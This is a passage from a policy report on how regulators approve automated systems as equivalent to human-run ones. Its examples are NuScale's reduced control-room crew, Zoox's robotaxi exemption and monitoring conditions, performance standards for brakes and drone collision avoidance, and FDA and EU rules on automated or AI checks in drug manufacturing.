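Two crews and three scenarios make only six trials, which is weak statistical evidence. Even if three-person crews failed in one in three such emergencies, they would get through six in a row about one time in 11. MASAI needed over 100,000 women to compare the rates of a rare harm, and a trial of that size isn't possible for reactor emergencies.

The case for three operators depends mainly on the reactor's design. In the accidents the design must withstand, operators don't have to do anything for 72 hours. In more extreme accidents, analysts found only two important operator actions, and one person can carry out either from the control room. The argument resembles Nuro's case for leaving out a windshield, because a plant that rarely needs its operators in an emergency loses little by having fewer. The simulator trials then tested whether three people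 could handle the remaining work.

The NRC accepted the plan in May 2021 as a basis for future exemption requests, provided that a plant keeps the features the argument relies on. A redesign that gave operators a third important action, or an important action that took two people, would need a new evaluation. A company that wants to run a plant would still have to request an exemption.

#### The third operator and the technical adviser

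NuScale carefully accounted for functions that the test did not cover. It listed 32 tasks that the technical adviser had performed and either dropped them as duplicates or gave them to other crew members. It also stated which jobs the three operators would not do, such as fighting fires and telephoning outside agencies in an emergency. The approval requires a new evaluation if a plant gives the operators such work.

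All three operators were in the simulator from the start of each scenario, although the plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on the site. When the NRC asked about this, NuScale replied that two people could stabilise the plant until the third came back. That is plausible given the reactor's design, but NuScale did not test it.

The scenarios were also short and busy. Operators of a highly automated plant mostly watch screens that show nothing wrong. After months of this, they may respond to a real emergency more slowly than test subjects who are expecting trouble. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the plan but warned that operators might become over-confident in the computer interface. It recommended drills in which the interface fails completely and others in which it fails partly, in confusing ways.

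The adviser's independence was the hardest function to replace. The NRC reasoned that the second senior operator could give the supervisor advice and an independent assessment. But the second operator belongs to the same crew, has the same training and looks at the same displays, so the two are more likely to make the same mistake than a supervisor and an outsider would be. Testing this would have required scenarios in which the crew started from a wrong diagnosis. The committee recommended adding independent engineering expertise during a plant's initial start-up, until operators had experience of running several reactors at once. Committee member Dennis Bley attached a separate paper on the value of an independent adviser.

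#### The part 53 rules

Companies can now avoid needing the exemption by applying under part 53, a framework for licensing advanced reactors. The NRC finished it in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), and it took effect on April 29. Plants licensed under the older parts 50 and 52 still have to follow 50.54(m) or get an exemption from it.

Part 53 requires an applicant to write a staffing plan and get the NRC's approval, instead of setting a number of operators (Code of Federal Regulations, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*). If a plant depends on its operators to limit the effects of an accident, the plan must use human factors analysis, the study of how people work with equipment, to show that the crew is large and qualified enough to maintain the safety functions. If the plant's design can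 limit those effects without operators, the plant needs only enough licensed operators to monitor the reactors continuously and to keep somebody responsible at all times.

An applicant under these rules doesn't have to show that its crew is as good as the one the old rule required, so it doesn't need to find a compliant crew for comparison when none ever existed. Without that fixed reference point, though, more depends on the judgement of the NRC's reviewers. They still use NUREG-1791, which the NRC has adapted for part 53.

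The new rules keep part of the adviser's role. Every staffing plan must explain how operators can get help from someone with an engineering or science degree, or a professional engineer's licence, when they meet a situation their procedures and training do not cover. The rule does not require this person to be in the control room or independent of the crew. NuScale's operators were to call off-shift engineers, and an arrangement like that might satisfy the rule.

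## Conditions and monitoring after approval

The NRC accepted NuScale's three-operator crew only for plants that keep the design features the safety argument relied on. Driving software can change in days, much faster than a reactor's design. Zoox verified a software fix on April 15, 2025, and had it in every affected robotaxi on public roads by April 17, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*.

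The evidence for an equivalence claim describes one version of a system, working in certain places with certain people standing by. If the developer changes any of these, the evidence no longer fully applies. The surroundings can also change without the developer doing anything, for instance when a city rebuilds its junctions. A regulator therefore has to keep checking whether its original finding still holds.

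### From fixed terms to operational authorizations

In the past, NHTSA seldom attached conditions to a general exemption, and when it did, it wrote a single set for the whole life of the vehicles. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), this worked badly for automated driving. A service may begin at low speed in one district and later expand well beyond that, so officials had to write terms for operations nobody could yet describe. NHTSA (2025) said in a June letter that it would instead oversee these vehicles through letters it could update, and that it expected to decide most exemption requests within months rather than years.

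Under the new arrangement, the published grant permanently requires the company to follow an operational authorization, a letter that sets out how the vehicles may run. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the grant, so the company can start at once. The company can later ask for new locations, different terms or new vehicle capabilities, and NHTSA can narrow, suspend or withdraw its permission.

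NHTSA discusses the conditions with the applicant before it grants an exemption, and it puts each authorization in the public docket. In *Zoox* (2026), the notice that opened the application for comment, NHTSA also asked for views on possible terms. Its guidance provides for publishing later authorizations, but not for public comment on them beforehand. Moving vehicles from a dry city to a rainy one could affect safety more than a missing mirror, yet only the exemption for the mirror requires public comment. NHTSA could add a short comment period for expansions and still be free to tighten the terms immediately.

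### The Zoox conditions

NHTSA granted Zoox's exemption because it found the car as safe as a compliant one, and it set conditions on how the cars run. Baker Donelson summarises most of them, and Carrier Management (2026), in a Reuters report, adds that all remote operators must be in the United States, that Zoox must publish maps of where its cars run, and that it may not sell the cars to the public.

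NHTSA (2025) set out in much more detail the 28 conditions on Zoox's permission for its earlier free demonstration rides. The permission expired on August 4, 2026, but it shows what such terms can involve.

| Subject | Commercial exemption, July 2026 | Demonstration permission, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants | Trained assistants available at all times | An attentive assistant on duty, ready to make each car stop or pull over |
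| Weather | No operation in adverse weather | No operation in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke, in winds above 25 miles an hour, or on flooded or icy roads |
| Young children | No unaccompanied passengers under eight | No passengers under eight; other minors only with an adult |
| Changes | Notice of milestone software and hardware releases | NHTSA's permission before any change in operation, with at least 45 days for a reply; newer software allowed if it had at least the same functionality |
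| Monthly reports | Events such as the ADS disengaging, lane departures and traffic citations | Unplanned disengagements, unplanned human help, lost connections of over 15 seconds, hard braking and acceleration, and each car's mileage |
| Incident reports | Crash data, video and police reports, within set periods | One business day for crashes and injuries; five for citations, unexpected lane departures and cars stuck in a lane for over two minutes |
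| Power to stop the service | NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorization, and can order every car to stop if there is an imminent safety risk | NHTSA could change, suspend or revoke the permission |

The limits on weather and passengers reduce risk from the first day. The reports to NHTSA cover only what has already happened, but they can shorten the time a fault stays on the road. In 2025 NHTSA required Zoox to report injuries involving similar vehicles abroad within 72 hours. The order to stop every car exists because all the cars run the same software, so a dangerous fault in one is probably in the rest.

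Operating limits work only if the system or a remote assistant can detect when the car has reached them. The 2025 permission banned driving in heavy smoke. In July 2026, while that ban was still in force, Zoox recalled all 105 of its cars because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly during active emergencies. A developer that relies on a limit to make its safety claim easier to prove also has to prove that the system or assistant will detect the limit in time.

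The 2025 software rule also had a gap, because "at least the same functionality" doesn't guarantee the same safety. A new version can do everything the old one did and do some of it worse. The monthly reports partly made up for this by requiring Zoox to give the software version for every event, which would let NHTSA see whether problems began with a particular release.

### The FDA's plans for updates

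The FDA can agree in advance which updates a company may make to an AI medical device, using a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on using them for AI in December 2024. A plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will make and test each one, sets the scores a new version must reach, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the company can release, without a new review, any update that fits the plan and passes the tests. Any other significant update needs a new submission.

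The plan for software that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans might allow the maker to retrain it on more scans, provided that the retrained version finds at least as many blockages as the approved one and wrongly flags no more healthy patients. The plan could not cover using the software to look for tumours, because that would be a new purpose.

The law also blocks one source of gradual decline. A company using the 510(k) route may compare its device only with the version of an earlier device that the FDA reviewed, not with a version updated under a plan, so declines from these updates can't build up from one comparison to the next.

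The maker runs the tests and marks its own results, which is a weakness. If it tests every update on the same stored scans, it will gradually produce software that suits those scans, and the scores will overstate how well the software works on new patients. The maker can reduce this problem by setting aside fresh scans that its engineers never see.

NHTSA could use such plans for part of its work. A full plan for driving software would be hard to write, because recorded drives can't show how other road users would have reacted to a new version. But Zoox and NHTSA could agree beforehand that Zoox may release a repair for a known fault as soon as it passes a fixed set of simulations and track tests. Without such an agreement, strictly requiring prior permission can do harm. If the April 2025 fix had needed a 45-day review, the cars would have had to stay parked or keep driving with the fault.

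### Changes that should reopen the claim

Neither agency could review every change in full, and most changes don't need it. A sensible rule is to reopen the equivalence claim when a change affects something the approval relied on. Five kinds of change are likely to have that effect.

| Change | How it can undermine the claim | What the developer should redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version can lose an ability or fail in a new way | The original tests, against the first approved version |
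| Data | New sensors, scanners or patients can lower accuracy even if the software stays the same | Tests on recent cases, separately for each group affected |
| Area of use | Hazards differ, and so does the human comparator | The comparator, the list of hazards and the field data |
| Volume of work | More copies can fail together, and human helpers can become overloaded | Tests of the whole service at the new size |
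| Human backup | Fewer, busier or less experienced people catch fewer errors | Tests of how quickly and how well people step in |

An increase in volume is easy to overlook because each car behaves just as it did before. If every robotaxi needs a three-minute call with a remote assistant once every 50 hours of driving, a fleet of 2,500 cars keeps only two or three assistants busy on average, and ten look like plenty. But if a power cut puts out the traffic lights and 500 cars call at once, ten assistants need two and a half hours to answer them all, and cars still waiting could be blocking fire engines.

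### Setting an alarm

Safety will sometimes decline without any change that the developer has noticed. To catch this, the regulator and the developer can agree on how many incidents will trigger an investigation.

Suppose a fleet as safe as its comparator would average two reportable incidents a month. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate λ, the chance of exactly k in a month follows the Poisson distribution, e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!. With λ = 2, the chances of 0 to 5 incidents add up to 98.3 per cent. An alarm that goes off at 6 or more would therefore sound falsely in about 1.7 per cent of months, or about once every five years. If the true rate doubles to 4 a month, the same alarm sounds in only about 21 per cent of months, so it would take more than four months on average to alert anyone.

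Lowering the alarm threshold catches a decline in safety sooner but causes more false alarms. Too many false alarms waste investigators' time and teach people to ignore later ones. Counting over a longer period, or counting more common events, improves both detection and the false alarm rate.

| Alarm | Sounds when nothing is wrong | Sounds when the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 6 incidents in a month | 1.7% | 21% |
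| 5 incidents in a month | 5.3% | 37% |
| 4 incidents in a month | 14% | 57% |
| 12 incidents in three months | 2.0% | 54% |
| 20 incidents in six months | 2.1% | 82% |
| 31 near misses in a month, if 20 are normal | 1.3% | 94% |

Over the same six months, a monthly alarm set at 6 has a 77 per cent chance of catching the doubled rate at least once, but also a 9.5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The six-month count does better on both, but it responds slowly to a sudden failure. If a bad update raises the rate fivefold, to 10 a month, the monthly alarm sounds 93 per cent of the time, so it makes sense to run both.

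Near misses give the strongest signal in the table, but a new software version can change how closely they track real harm. NHTSA's 2025 conditions relied on events that are easy to measure, such as a car stopping in a lane for more than two minutes or braking harder than 0.5 g (half the acceleration of gravity).

The expected number of incidents also has to be adjusted for mileage. If a fleet that has two incidents a month grows from 105 cars to 2,500 and stays just as safe, it will have about 48 a month, and an alarm set at 6 will go off every month. This is one reason the monthly mileage reports matter. Changes in reporting rules can also make the counts misleading. In June 2025 NHTSA narrowed the range of crashes that must be reported under a separate order covering all companies with automated driving systems, so a drop in reports after that date would not show that the cars had improved.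 NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving such systems between then and the end of the year.

The response can vary with the strength of the signal. At 4 incidents in a month, NHTSA might ask for an explanation, which is a small burden if the alarm is false. At 6, it could reduce the service area. It could stop the fleet after a single crash that revealed a serious fault, whatever the monthly count.

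### How permission ends

Zoox may build cars under its exemption until July 31, 2028. To keep building while NHTSA considers a renewal, it must apply by June 1, 2028. A renewal follows the same process as the first application, including public comment and new findings. The company must state how many exempt vehicles it has sold or deployed, and NHTSA also suggests describing every hardware and software change since the last grant. Renewal is a natural time to test the equivalence claim again, because the company should have two years of records from paid service by then.

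If someone petitions NHTSA to end or change the exemption early, the agency publishes notices of the petition and its decision, so critics can use Zoox's maps and any published incident data to make a case on the record.

The cars can stay on the road after the exemption expires, but its terms still bind them, so NHTSA can restrict them years after the last one is built. To take the existing fleet off the road, the agency would presumably use the operational authorization, since ending the exemption mainly stops the company from building more cars. The demonstration permission was much stricter. Within 15 days of its end, Zoox had to prove that it had exported or destroyed the cars or would keep them off public roads, though the new exemption can now cover the same vehicles.

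It also matters whether an approval ends or continues when the agency does nothing. Aurora's short waivers ended unless FMCSA renewed them, whereas Zoox's cars can keep running unless NHTSA acts. By 2028 there could be 5,000 of these cars, with regular passengers and employees who depend on them, and an agency will hesitate to shut down the service over a moderate decline in safety. Operational authorizations allow a smaller response, such as closing one district or stopping night service.

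The exemption could also become unnecessary. According to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA expects this to happen once it has updated the standards. Cars built to the new standards would then need no operational authorization, and the conditions in it would apply to those cars only if NHTSA put the conditions in a rule.

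### Whether conditions can make up for thin evidence

Critics can fairly object that conditions and monitoring let an agency approve a system first and look for proof later. A promise to report crashes does not make a finding of equal safety true on the day of approval. If the system turns out to be less safe, the missing evidence will come from the people it injures, many of whom never chose to take part.

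The reply to critics is that some evidence comes only from use. On August 26, 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made too wide a right turn, crossed partly into the opposite lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, the company analysed the problem until December 5, and the recall covered software from before December 19. Zoox had already been testing for years when the fault appeared on a public road. The case also supports the critics, because nearly four months passed between the event and the corrected software.

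Which side is right depends on what the conditions do. A ban on driving in bad weather or a low speed limit narrows the safety claim, so the developer needs less evidence to support it. Reporting duties and the power to stop the fleet limit how long a mistake lasts but don't narrow the claim, so they justify approval only if the initial fleet is small enough that a mistake would do little harm.

The 2025 permission followed this logic. Zoox could run no more than 50 cars at a time until it had filed a report on a full month of service, supplied further data and met with NHTSA. At 100 miles per car per day, 50 cars cover 150,000 miles in a month. Human drivers would have about 0.6 injury crashes over that distance on roads like those Waymo uses, so the review could reveal an obvious fault but could not show that Zoox was as safe as human drivers. With 2,500 cars, human drivers would have about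 28 injury crashes a month, and a fleet twice as dangerous would stand out almost immediately, but only after roughly 28 additional injury crashes.

Congress set the same legal limit of 2,500 vehicles a year for every applicant, regardless of how much evidence each one has, so the limit doesn't tie a fleet's growth to its record. An operational authorization could tie each increase in the fleet to the miles already driven and the results so far, with the alarm levels agreed before the count begins.

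## Turning an exemption into a performance standard

Zoox's exemption and its conditions cover one company for two years. If other companies want to leave out the same equipment for the same reason, an agency can keep deciding each request separately, or it can change the rule for everyone. A new rule removes the quota and the expiry date, but also the agency's chance to examine each vehicle before anyone rides in it.

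### When to change the rule

An agency is ready to change a rule when its reason for granting exemptions holds for a whole class of vehicles and the agency can describe what those vehicles must do in terms anyone can check. The mirror exemption meets the first condition. NHTSA accepted in 2020 that Nuro's delivery vehicle didn't need mirrors because nobody would look in them, and that is true of any vehicle without a driver.

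An agency need not wait for many exemption requests before changing a standard. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) concerns the display that shows which gear a car is in. NHTSA expects makers of cars without driving controls to seek exemptions rather than install a display nobody needs, so it proposes to change the standard now.

FMCSA can't yet write a performance standard for the warning beacons on driverless trucks, because it doesn't know how much the triangles they replace help. For now, it could only copy the exemption's brightness levels and mounting points into a rule, which would be a new design standard. Once its planned experiment shows how early people respond to triangles, it could require any warning device to produce a response at least as early.

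### Dropping a requirement or restating it

For cars without driving controls, NHTSA can drop a requirement if the function it covers is no longer needed, or restate it as a measurable result if the function still matters. Its 2026 proposals do both.

| Standard | Requirement written for a driver | Proposal for vehicles without driving controls | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 102, transmission | Display of the gear positions | No display | Drop |
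| Nos. 103 and 104, windshield | Defrosting, wiping and washing | No requirement | Drop |
| No. 110, tyres | Placard on the driver's side | Placard on the left side | Reword the location |
| No. 135, service brake | Foot control; stop within 70 metres | No foot control; same distance, measured from the electronic command | Drop the control, restate the test |
| No. 135, parking brake | Hand or foot control; hold the car on a slope | No hand or foot control; same slope test | Drop the control, keep the test |

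The gear display is the easiest case. It exists to stop drivers from choosing the wrong gear or forgetting which one the car is in, and an ADS doesn't need a display to avoid either mistake. NHTSA adds that the display doesn't show what the car will do next, so it doesn't help people nearby either.

Dropping the windshield standards is more debatable, because an ADS's sensors also need a clear view. NHTSA relies on its authority over defects here, warning that a manufacturer's failure to monitor and clear its sensors "could constitute a vehicle safety defect". It also expects manufacturers to give passengers a safe way out of the car, for example by warning them of approaching traffic. But a defect case usually starts after something has gone wrong, and manufacturers have no numerical standard to meet beforehand.

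NHTSA could have restated the requirement instead. The defrosting standard already measures a result, since the industry test it adopted required 80 per cent of the critical area of a frosted windshield to be clear after 20 minutes. A version for sensors could require them to recover a set share of their normal detection range in the same time, or the car to stay parked until they do. Companies use different sensors, but a tester can measure how far away each one detects the same target.

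The parking brake standard shows how to separate a result from a design. It currently requires a friction brake, because a driver might once have needed it to stop the car if the main brakes failed. NHTSA proposes to drop that requirement. According to Crowell & Moring, the parking brake would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20 per cent slope, facing either way, by mechanical means alone. The mechanical requirement is still a design rule, but it has a clear purpose, since a brake that needs electricity to hold could release in a power failure.

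All of these changes were still proposals at the end of July 2026, and NHTSA gave the public an extra 30 days to comment on the brake standard. It also plans to revise the standards for controls and displays, lamps, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and airbag warnings (NHTSA). Together, the proposals and plans cover seven of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption. They leave out No. 205, on glazing, so a company with a similar car might still need an exemption from that one. The changes also don't help a robotaxi converted from an ordinary car, because a vehicle with a steering wheel and pedals that an occupant can use must meet every existing requirement.

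### Testing brakes without a pedal

Restating a requirement also means rewriting its test. For this, NHTSA paid for research on technical translations, which remove a standard's references to manual controls but keep its engineering demands. The fourth volume of that work, *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Stowe, Kizyma and colleagues, 2025), describes trials of brake tests that need no pedal.

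At the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, the researchers modified a 2013 Cadillac so that a computer could steer, accelerate, brake and change gear. They then ran the standard's stopping test in three ways. A driver used the ordinary pedal, a person in the passenger seat used the wheel and pedals of a game controller, and a script sent commands directly to the car. The sequence was the same each time:

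1. Accelerate to between 106 and 112 km/h.
2. Release the throttle and coast down to about 103 km/h.
3. Shift into neutral.
4. Brake at 100 km/h until the car stops.

For the script, the researchers replaced the limit on pedal force with a target deceleration. Stopping a car within 70 metres from 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) takes a steady deceleration of 27.8² ÷ (2 × 70), or about 5.5 metres per second squared. The script was the most consistent method. The standard deviation of its stopping times was no more than 3 per cent of the average, compared with 8 per cent for the two methods that used a person.

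A target like this shows that the car can meet the limit, but not how hard it can brake in an emergency. Ganesh Shete, a vehicle compliance specialist, points out in Automotive Testing Technology International that the industry has not agreed on which electronic signal corresponds to a driver's panic stop. NHTSA proposes to let each manufacturer specify the input for its own car. Independent laboratories would then need the manufacturer's private list of signals to run the test.

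The standard also requires stops with parts of the brake system disabled, but its limits for these tests are outdated. If the power brake unit fails, a car may take 168 metres to stop from 100 km/h instead of 70. Stowe and colleagues watched two companies cut the power to the main brakes of their automated vehicles. Backup brakes took over, and one company's car stopped sooner than it did with everything working, because the company had tuned the main system for comfort and the backup for stopping. For cars like these, the 168-metre limit tests little more than whether a backup exists, and NHTSA could require much more of the backup.

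Running these tests was awkward because an ADS that detects a serious fault may keep the car from driving. One company triggered the fault by remote control after braking had begun, and the other triggered it in software just before braking. Neither test would have been possible without the developer's help. A third company built a removable steering wheel and pedals, which would let testers follow the existing procedure, but it had not finished connecting them to the car's electronics. Such a connection also gives hackers another way to access the car's systems.

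Shete raises another problem, which concerns hot brakes, because they grip less well. The standard allows 89 metres for the better of two stops after repeated heavy braking. Software that aims for a fixed deceleration will apply more brake pressure as the brakes fade, and NHTSA's proposal doesn't settle whether testers should switch off this compensation. If the same software always runs on the road, they should probably leave it on, since the standard exists to make cars stop. But they should record the brake pressure, which shows how much reserve is left.

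The method works for steering too. The stability control test turns the steering wheel in a set pattern, so a car without a steering wheel needs a different input. On the Cadillac, one degree at the front wheel carrying less load in the turn corresponded to about 16 degrees at the steering wheel. When the researchers controlled the front wheel instead, the car's rate of turn at the main checkpoint differed by less than half a per cent from its rate in the steering wheel test.

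### Standards for the driving itself

None of these tests measures whether the software brakes at the right moment. A rule on when the software brakes has to satisfy the vehicle safety law, which requires each standard to meet a safety need, be practicable and be "stated in objective terms" (NHTSA). The test procedure must also be objective, and manufacturers must be able to use it to make sure their vehicles comply.

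"Drive carefully near parked cars" fails this requirement because two inspectors could disagree about the same car. An objective test could have a dummy pedestrian step out 25 metres ahead of a car moving at 40 km/h and require the car to stop before reaching it. Braking at 5.5 metres per second squared takes about 11 metres. That leaves 14 metres, or just over 1.2 seconds, for the software to notice the dummy and decide to brake, which the brake standard does not cover.

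One such test covers one situation, and a developer can train its software until it passes. NHTSA could publish a range of distances, speeds, clothing and lighting, and choose a combination at random on the day of the test. The test would still be objective, but the developer would have to prepare for the whole range. No list of situations will include every situation a car could encounter in a city, though.

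NHTSA announced on March 10, 2026, that it was starting a rulemaking on ADS performance, which it expects to produce one or more standards. In July it announced A2SCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, to gather data and speed up the work (NHTSA). The consortium would run until about mid-2029, but Morrison expects the first standard before the administration ends in January of that year. To meet that date, NHTSA would have to write the standard from early results or limit it to a few behaviours that testers already know how to measure.

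On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted a global regulation on automated driving, along with a companion regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The global regulation centres on a safety case and sets no single performance threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor it after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In a session report on the same site, the Japanese co-chair explained that the drafts rely on these measures more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs).

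A safety case covers situations that no test list foresees, but a competent authority has to read it and reject it if it is bad. The United States voted for the regulation, but the vote did not change US law, so NHTSA would have to go through its own rulemaking. NHTSA also doesn't approve vehicles before sale. It could check objectively whether a manufacturer has written a safety case, but judging the quality of the case objectively would be much harder. On June 26 it also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme that would have given independent assessors a role in judging safety, because it expected few companies to join (Crowell & Moring).

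ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, expected the UN rules to take effect in late July 2026. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, called them the beginning of a framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, FIA, 2026).

The draft BUILD 250 Act would combine a safety case with its comparison of automated and human-driven trucks. The case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the truck can run, the tests and the protection against hacking. It would also have to explain how the truck recognises the limits of those conditions, detects pedestrians and stops safely. According to Baker Donelson, Congress's work on the draft appears to have stalled.

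### A worked conversion: see and avoid

Aviation offers a more complete example of turning a human duty into a number. When the weather allows, US flight rules require anyone operating an aircraft to keep watch to see and avoid other aircraft. Nobody can do this for a drone flying beyond its operator's sight. The operator can ask for a waiver, but drone companies wanted a requirement that equipment could meet.

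The pilot's duty has three parts: noticing the other aircraft, judging whether it is a threat, and moving out of its way in time. A performance standard also has to define "avoid", because pilots were told only to stay "well clear" and each decided what that meant. For small drones, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommended in 2018 that the drone stay at least 2,000 feet away horizontally or 250 feet vertically. They chose these distances so that if an aircraft came within both and neither aircraft reacted, the chance of a near mid-air collision would be about one in ten. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

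ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, then set limits on how often equipment may fail. Its standard for small drones, F3442, uses a risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ chance without it

The ratio may be at most 0.18 for aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 for those that don't. The corresponding limits for failing to stay well clear are 0.40 and 0.50.

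Suppose a developer simulates 100,000 encounters based on real flight paths. Without any avoidance, 2,000 end in a near mid-air collision. With the system, 300 do, so the ratio is 0.15 and the system passes the stricter limit. Perhaps the system failed to prevent 250 of those and caused the other 50 by turning the drone into another aircraft's path. Both kinds count toward the ratio, so it includes a hazard that the old process didn't have in this form.

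The simulation is only as good as its sensor data, which have to come from flight tests. The tests also show what range the sensor needs. If a light aircraft at 120 knots and a drone at 60 knots fly towards each other, the gap between them shrinks by about 300 feet per second. If the drone needs 20 seconds to detect the aircraft, decide and descend, its sensor needs a range of about 8,100 feet for it to finish before the gap shrinks to 2,000 feet.

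In flight tests that J. W. Andrews of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in 1991, pilots who had no warning saw the other aircraft in 36 of 64 encounters. Even if they had avoided every aircraft they saw, their risk ratio would be 0.44, so the 0.18 and 0.30 limits are both stricter than a single human lookout. But when two aircraft with pilots meet, either pilot can see the other aircraft. If their misses are independent, both miss 19 per cent of the time (0.44 × 0.44), which is almost the same as the 0.18 limit and better than 0.30. A small drone is very hard to see from a cockpit, so avoiding a collision depends almost entirely on the drone's own system, and the two-pilot figure seems the fairer comparison.

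The ratio doesn't account for how often aircraft meet. A drone with a ratio of 0.30 has ten times as many near mid-air collisions in airspace with ten times as many encounters, so a complete rule also needs limits on where the drone may fly. The Federal Aviation Administration's August 2025 proposal for drones flying beyond their operators' sight partly addressed this by reducing the drones' duty to give way. Outside the busiest airspace and most crowded areas, they would broadly have to give way only to aircraft that broadcast their position or are using an airport. Such drones would be cheaper to build, but pilots who can barely see a drone would again have to do some of the lookout.

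### What a performance standard can get wrong

Economists and policy researchers have long favoured performance standards because companies can meet them with designs that regulators haven't thought of. David Hemenway, who compared performance and design standards for the US National Bureau of Standards in 1980, also saw that regulators keep writing design standards because they are easier to write and check. An inspector can see whether a car has a brake pedal, but measuring its stopping distance takes a track and instruments.

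A large company can spread the cost of proving equal safety through a year of flight tests over thousands of drones, while a small one may prefer to buy a part that the rule already accepts. Coglianese argued in a 2017 article that the case for performance standards is based more on theory than on evidence of how they have worked.

A company can pass a test without achieving the result the test is meant to ensure, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Their software recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test, such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars released up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators exposed the scheme in 2015, after researchers measured emissions from cars in ordinary driving. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

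The brake proposal has a similar weakness, because the manufacturer would choose the command that starts the test stop and its software could easily distinguish a test from a real emergency. Driverless cars record their hard stops, so NHTSA could check for this without a pedal or a track by comparing stopping distances on the road with those in the test.

New Zealand's leaking buildings show how a performance standard can fail without competent oversight. A 1991 law replaced detailed building rules with a code that set required results, such as keeping water out. Builders turned to new cladding and, later, untreated timber frames, while councils and private certifiers approved work they couldn't properly judge. Water got in and the frames rotted. A 2009 estimate for the government put the damage at about 42,000 homes and more than NZ$11 billion.

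Peter May, a political scientist who studied the case, put much of the blame on weak accountability. That seems right, since a leak can take years to show, and by then the builder may have gone out of business. Robotaxi failures show up sooner, and NHTSA can order recalls. But US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so nobody else would check compliance with a vague driving standard before the cars carry passengers.

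A rule can limit these risks by stating the required result and also listing a design that automatically satisfies it. A future rule on stopped trucks could require a measured warning distance and accept triangles without further proof, so that small operators would have nothing to test. The listed designs need to be chosen as carefully as the test. New Zealand's code also had accepted solutions, and an approved standard allowed the untreated timber.

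## Making the case for an AI agent in regulated work

NHTSA's standards cover the car and not the driver, so the agency could approve Zoox's robotaxi without deciding how well its software drove. A rule that requires a pharmacist to review a prescription, or a second person to check a weight, governs the human task. The compliant version is a person, so a developer can't leave the software out of the comparison by running the same software in both versions. The developer has to prove that the machine is competent to take over the task.

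Companies now propose using AI agents for regulated work. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. For example, an agent that renews prescriptions might question the patient, look up earlier prescriptions and send the order to a pharmacy.

An agent is easier to test than a robotaxi in one respect. Testers can run it on thousands of old files without endangering anyone, and the files don't change in response to what the agent does. But somebody has to know the right answer for each file, and few employers have measured how often their own staff make mistakes.

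### Automated checks in drug factories

US rules require two people for many steps in making a medicine, including adding ingredients, calculating the yield and cleaning major equipment. One person performs the step and another verifies it. The batch record, which documents how the factory made each batch, must identify who performed each significant step and who supervised or checked it.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, 21 CFR 211.68(c), lets automated equipment replace one of the two people otherwise needed to perform and check an operation, if "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation". The manufacturer must also calibrate or inspect the equipment under a written programme, control who can change the records, and check the data going in and out. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that the equipment is as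 good as the worker it replaces.

The clause does not let a machine take the second person's place. FDA's 2008 notice adopting the clause includes several requests to allow this, one of which described a system that scans bar codes to confirm that an operator has the right ingredient. FDA refused, and it also refused to let equipment both perform and check a step. It cited its 1995 position that "no automated system exists that can completely substitute for human oversight". It left laboratory records out of the clause, so a second person must still review those.

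FDA does not require the human checker to repeat every calculation or watch every ingredient go in. How often the person should check depends on the equipment and its controls.

FDA's *Computerized Drug Processing; Identification of "Persons" on Batch Production and Control Records* (1982) comes closer to an equivalence test. It accepts that a computer may check a production step with "the same or higher degree of assurance" as a person. The manufacturer has to show that the computer examines the conditions a human would look for, and does so at least as accurately. In 2008 a commenter argued that this already allowed firms to automate checking. FDA replied that the document only explains how to identify "persons" in a batch record and does not remove the need for human oversight.

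FDA's position is hard to defend for the bar-code scanner, which is probably better than a tired colleague at comparing two numbers. It makes more sense for language models, which can make mistakes that are difficult to predict. A person and a machine are also less likely to make the same mistake than two copies of one program are.

The European Union is considering a stricter approach. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on new manufacturing guidelines, including an annex on AI (RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*). The draft stated that generative AI and large language models, which most AI agents use, should not be used in critical manufacturing applications (GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*). For the models it did allow, the draft required a pass mark at least as high as the performance of the process being replaced. A firm would therefore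 have to measure its old process first.

GMP Publishing reports that many respondents opposed a flat ban and wanted the rules to depend on the intended use and its risk. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing the ban and scheduled a workshop on it for June 30 and July 1, 2026. The annex was still a draft in August, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), and Scilife reports that EMA aims to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. If the ban survives, companies will not be able to use a language model for a critical check covered by the annex, whatever evidence they have.

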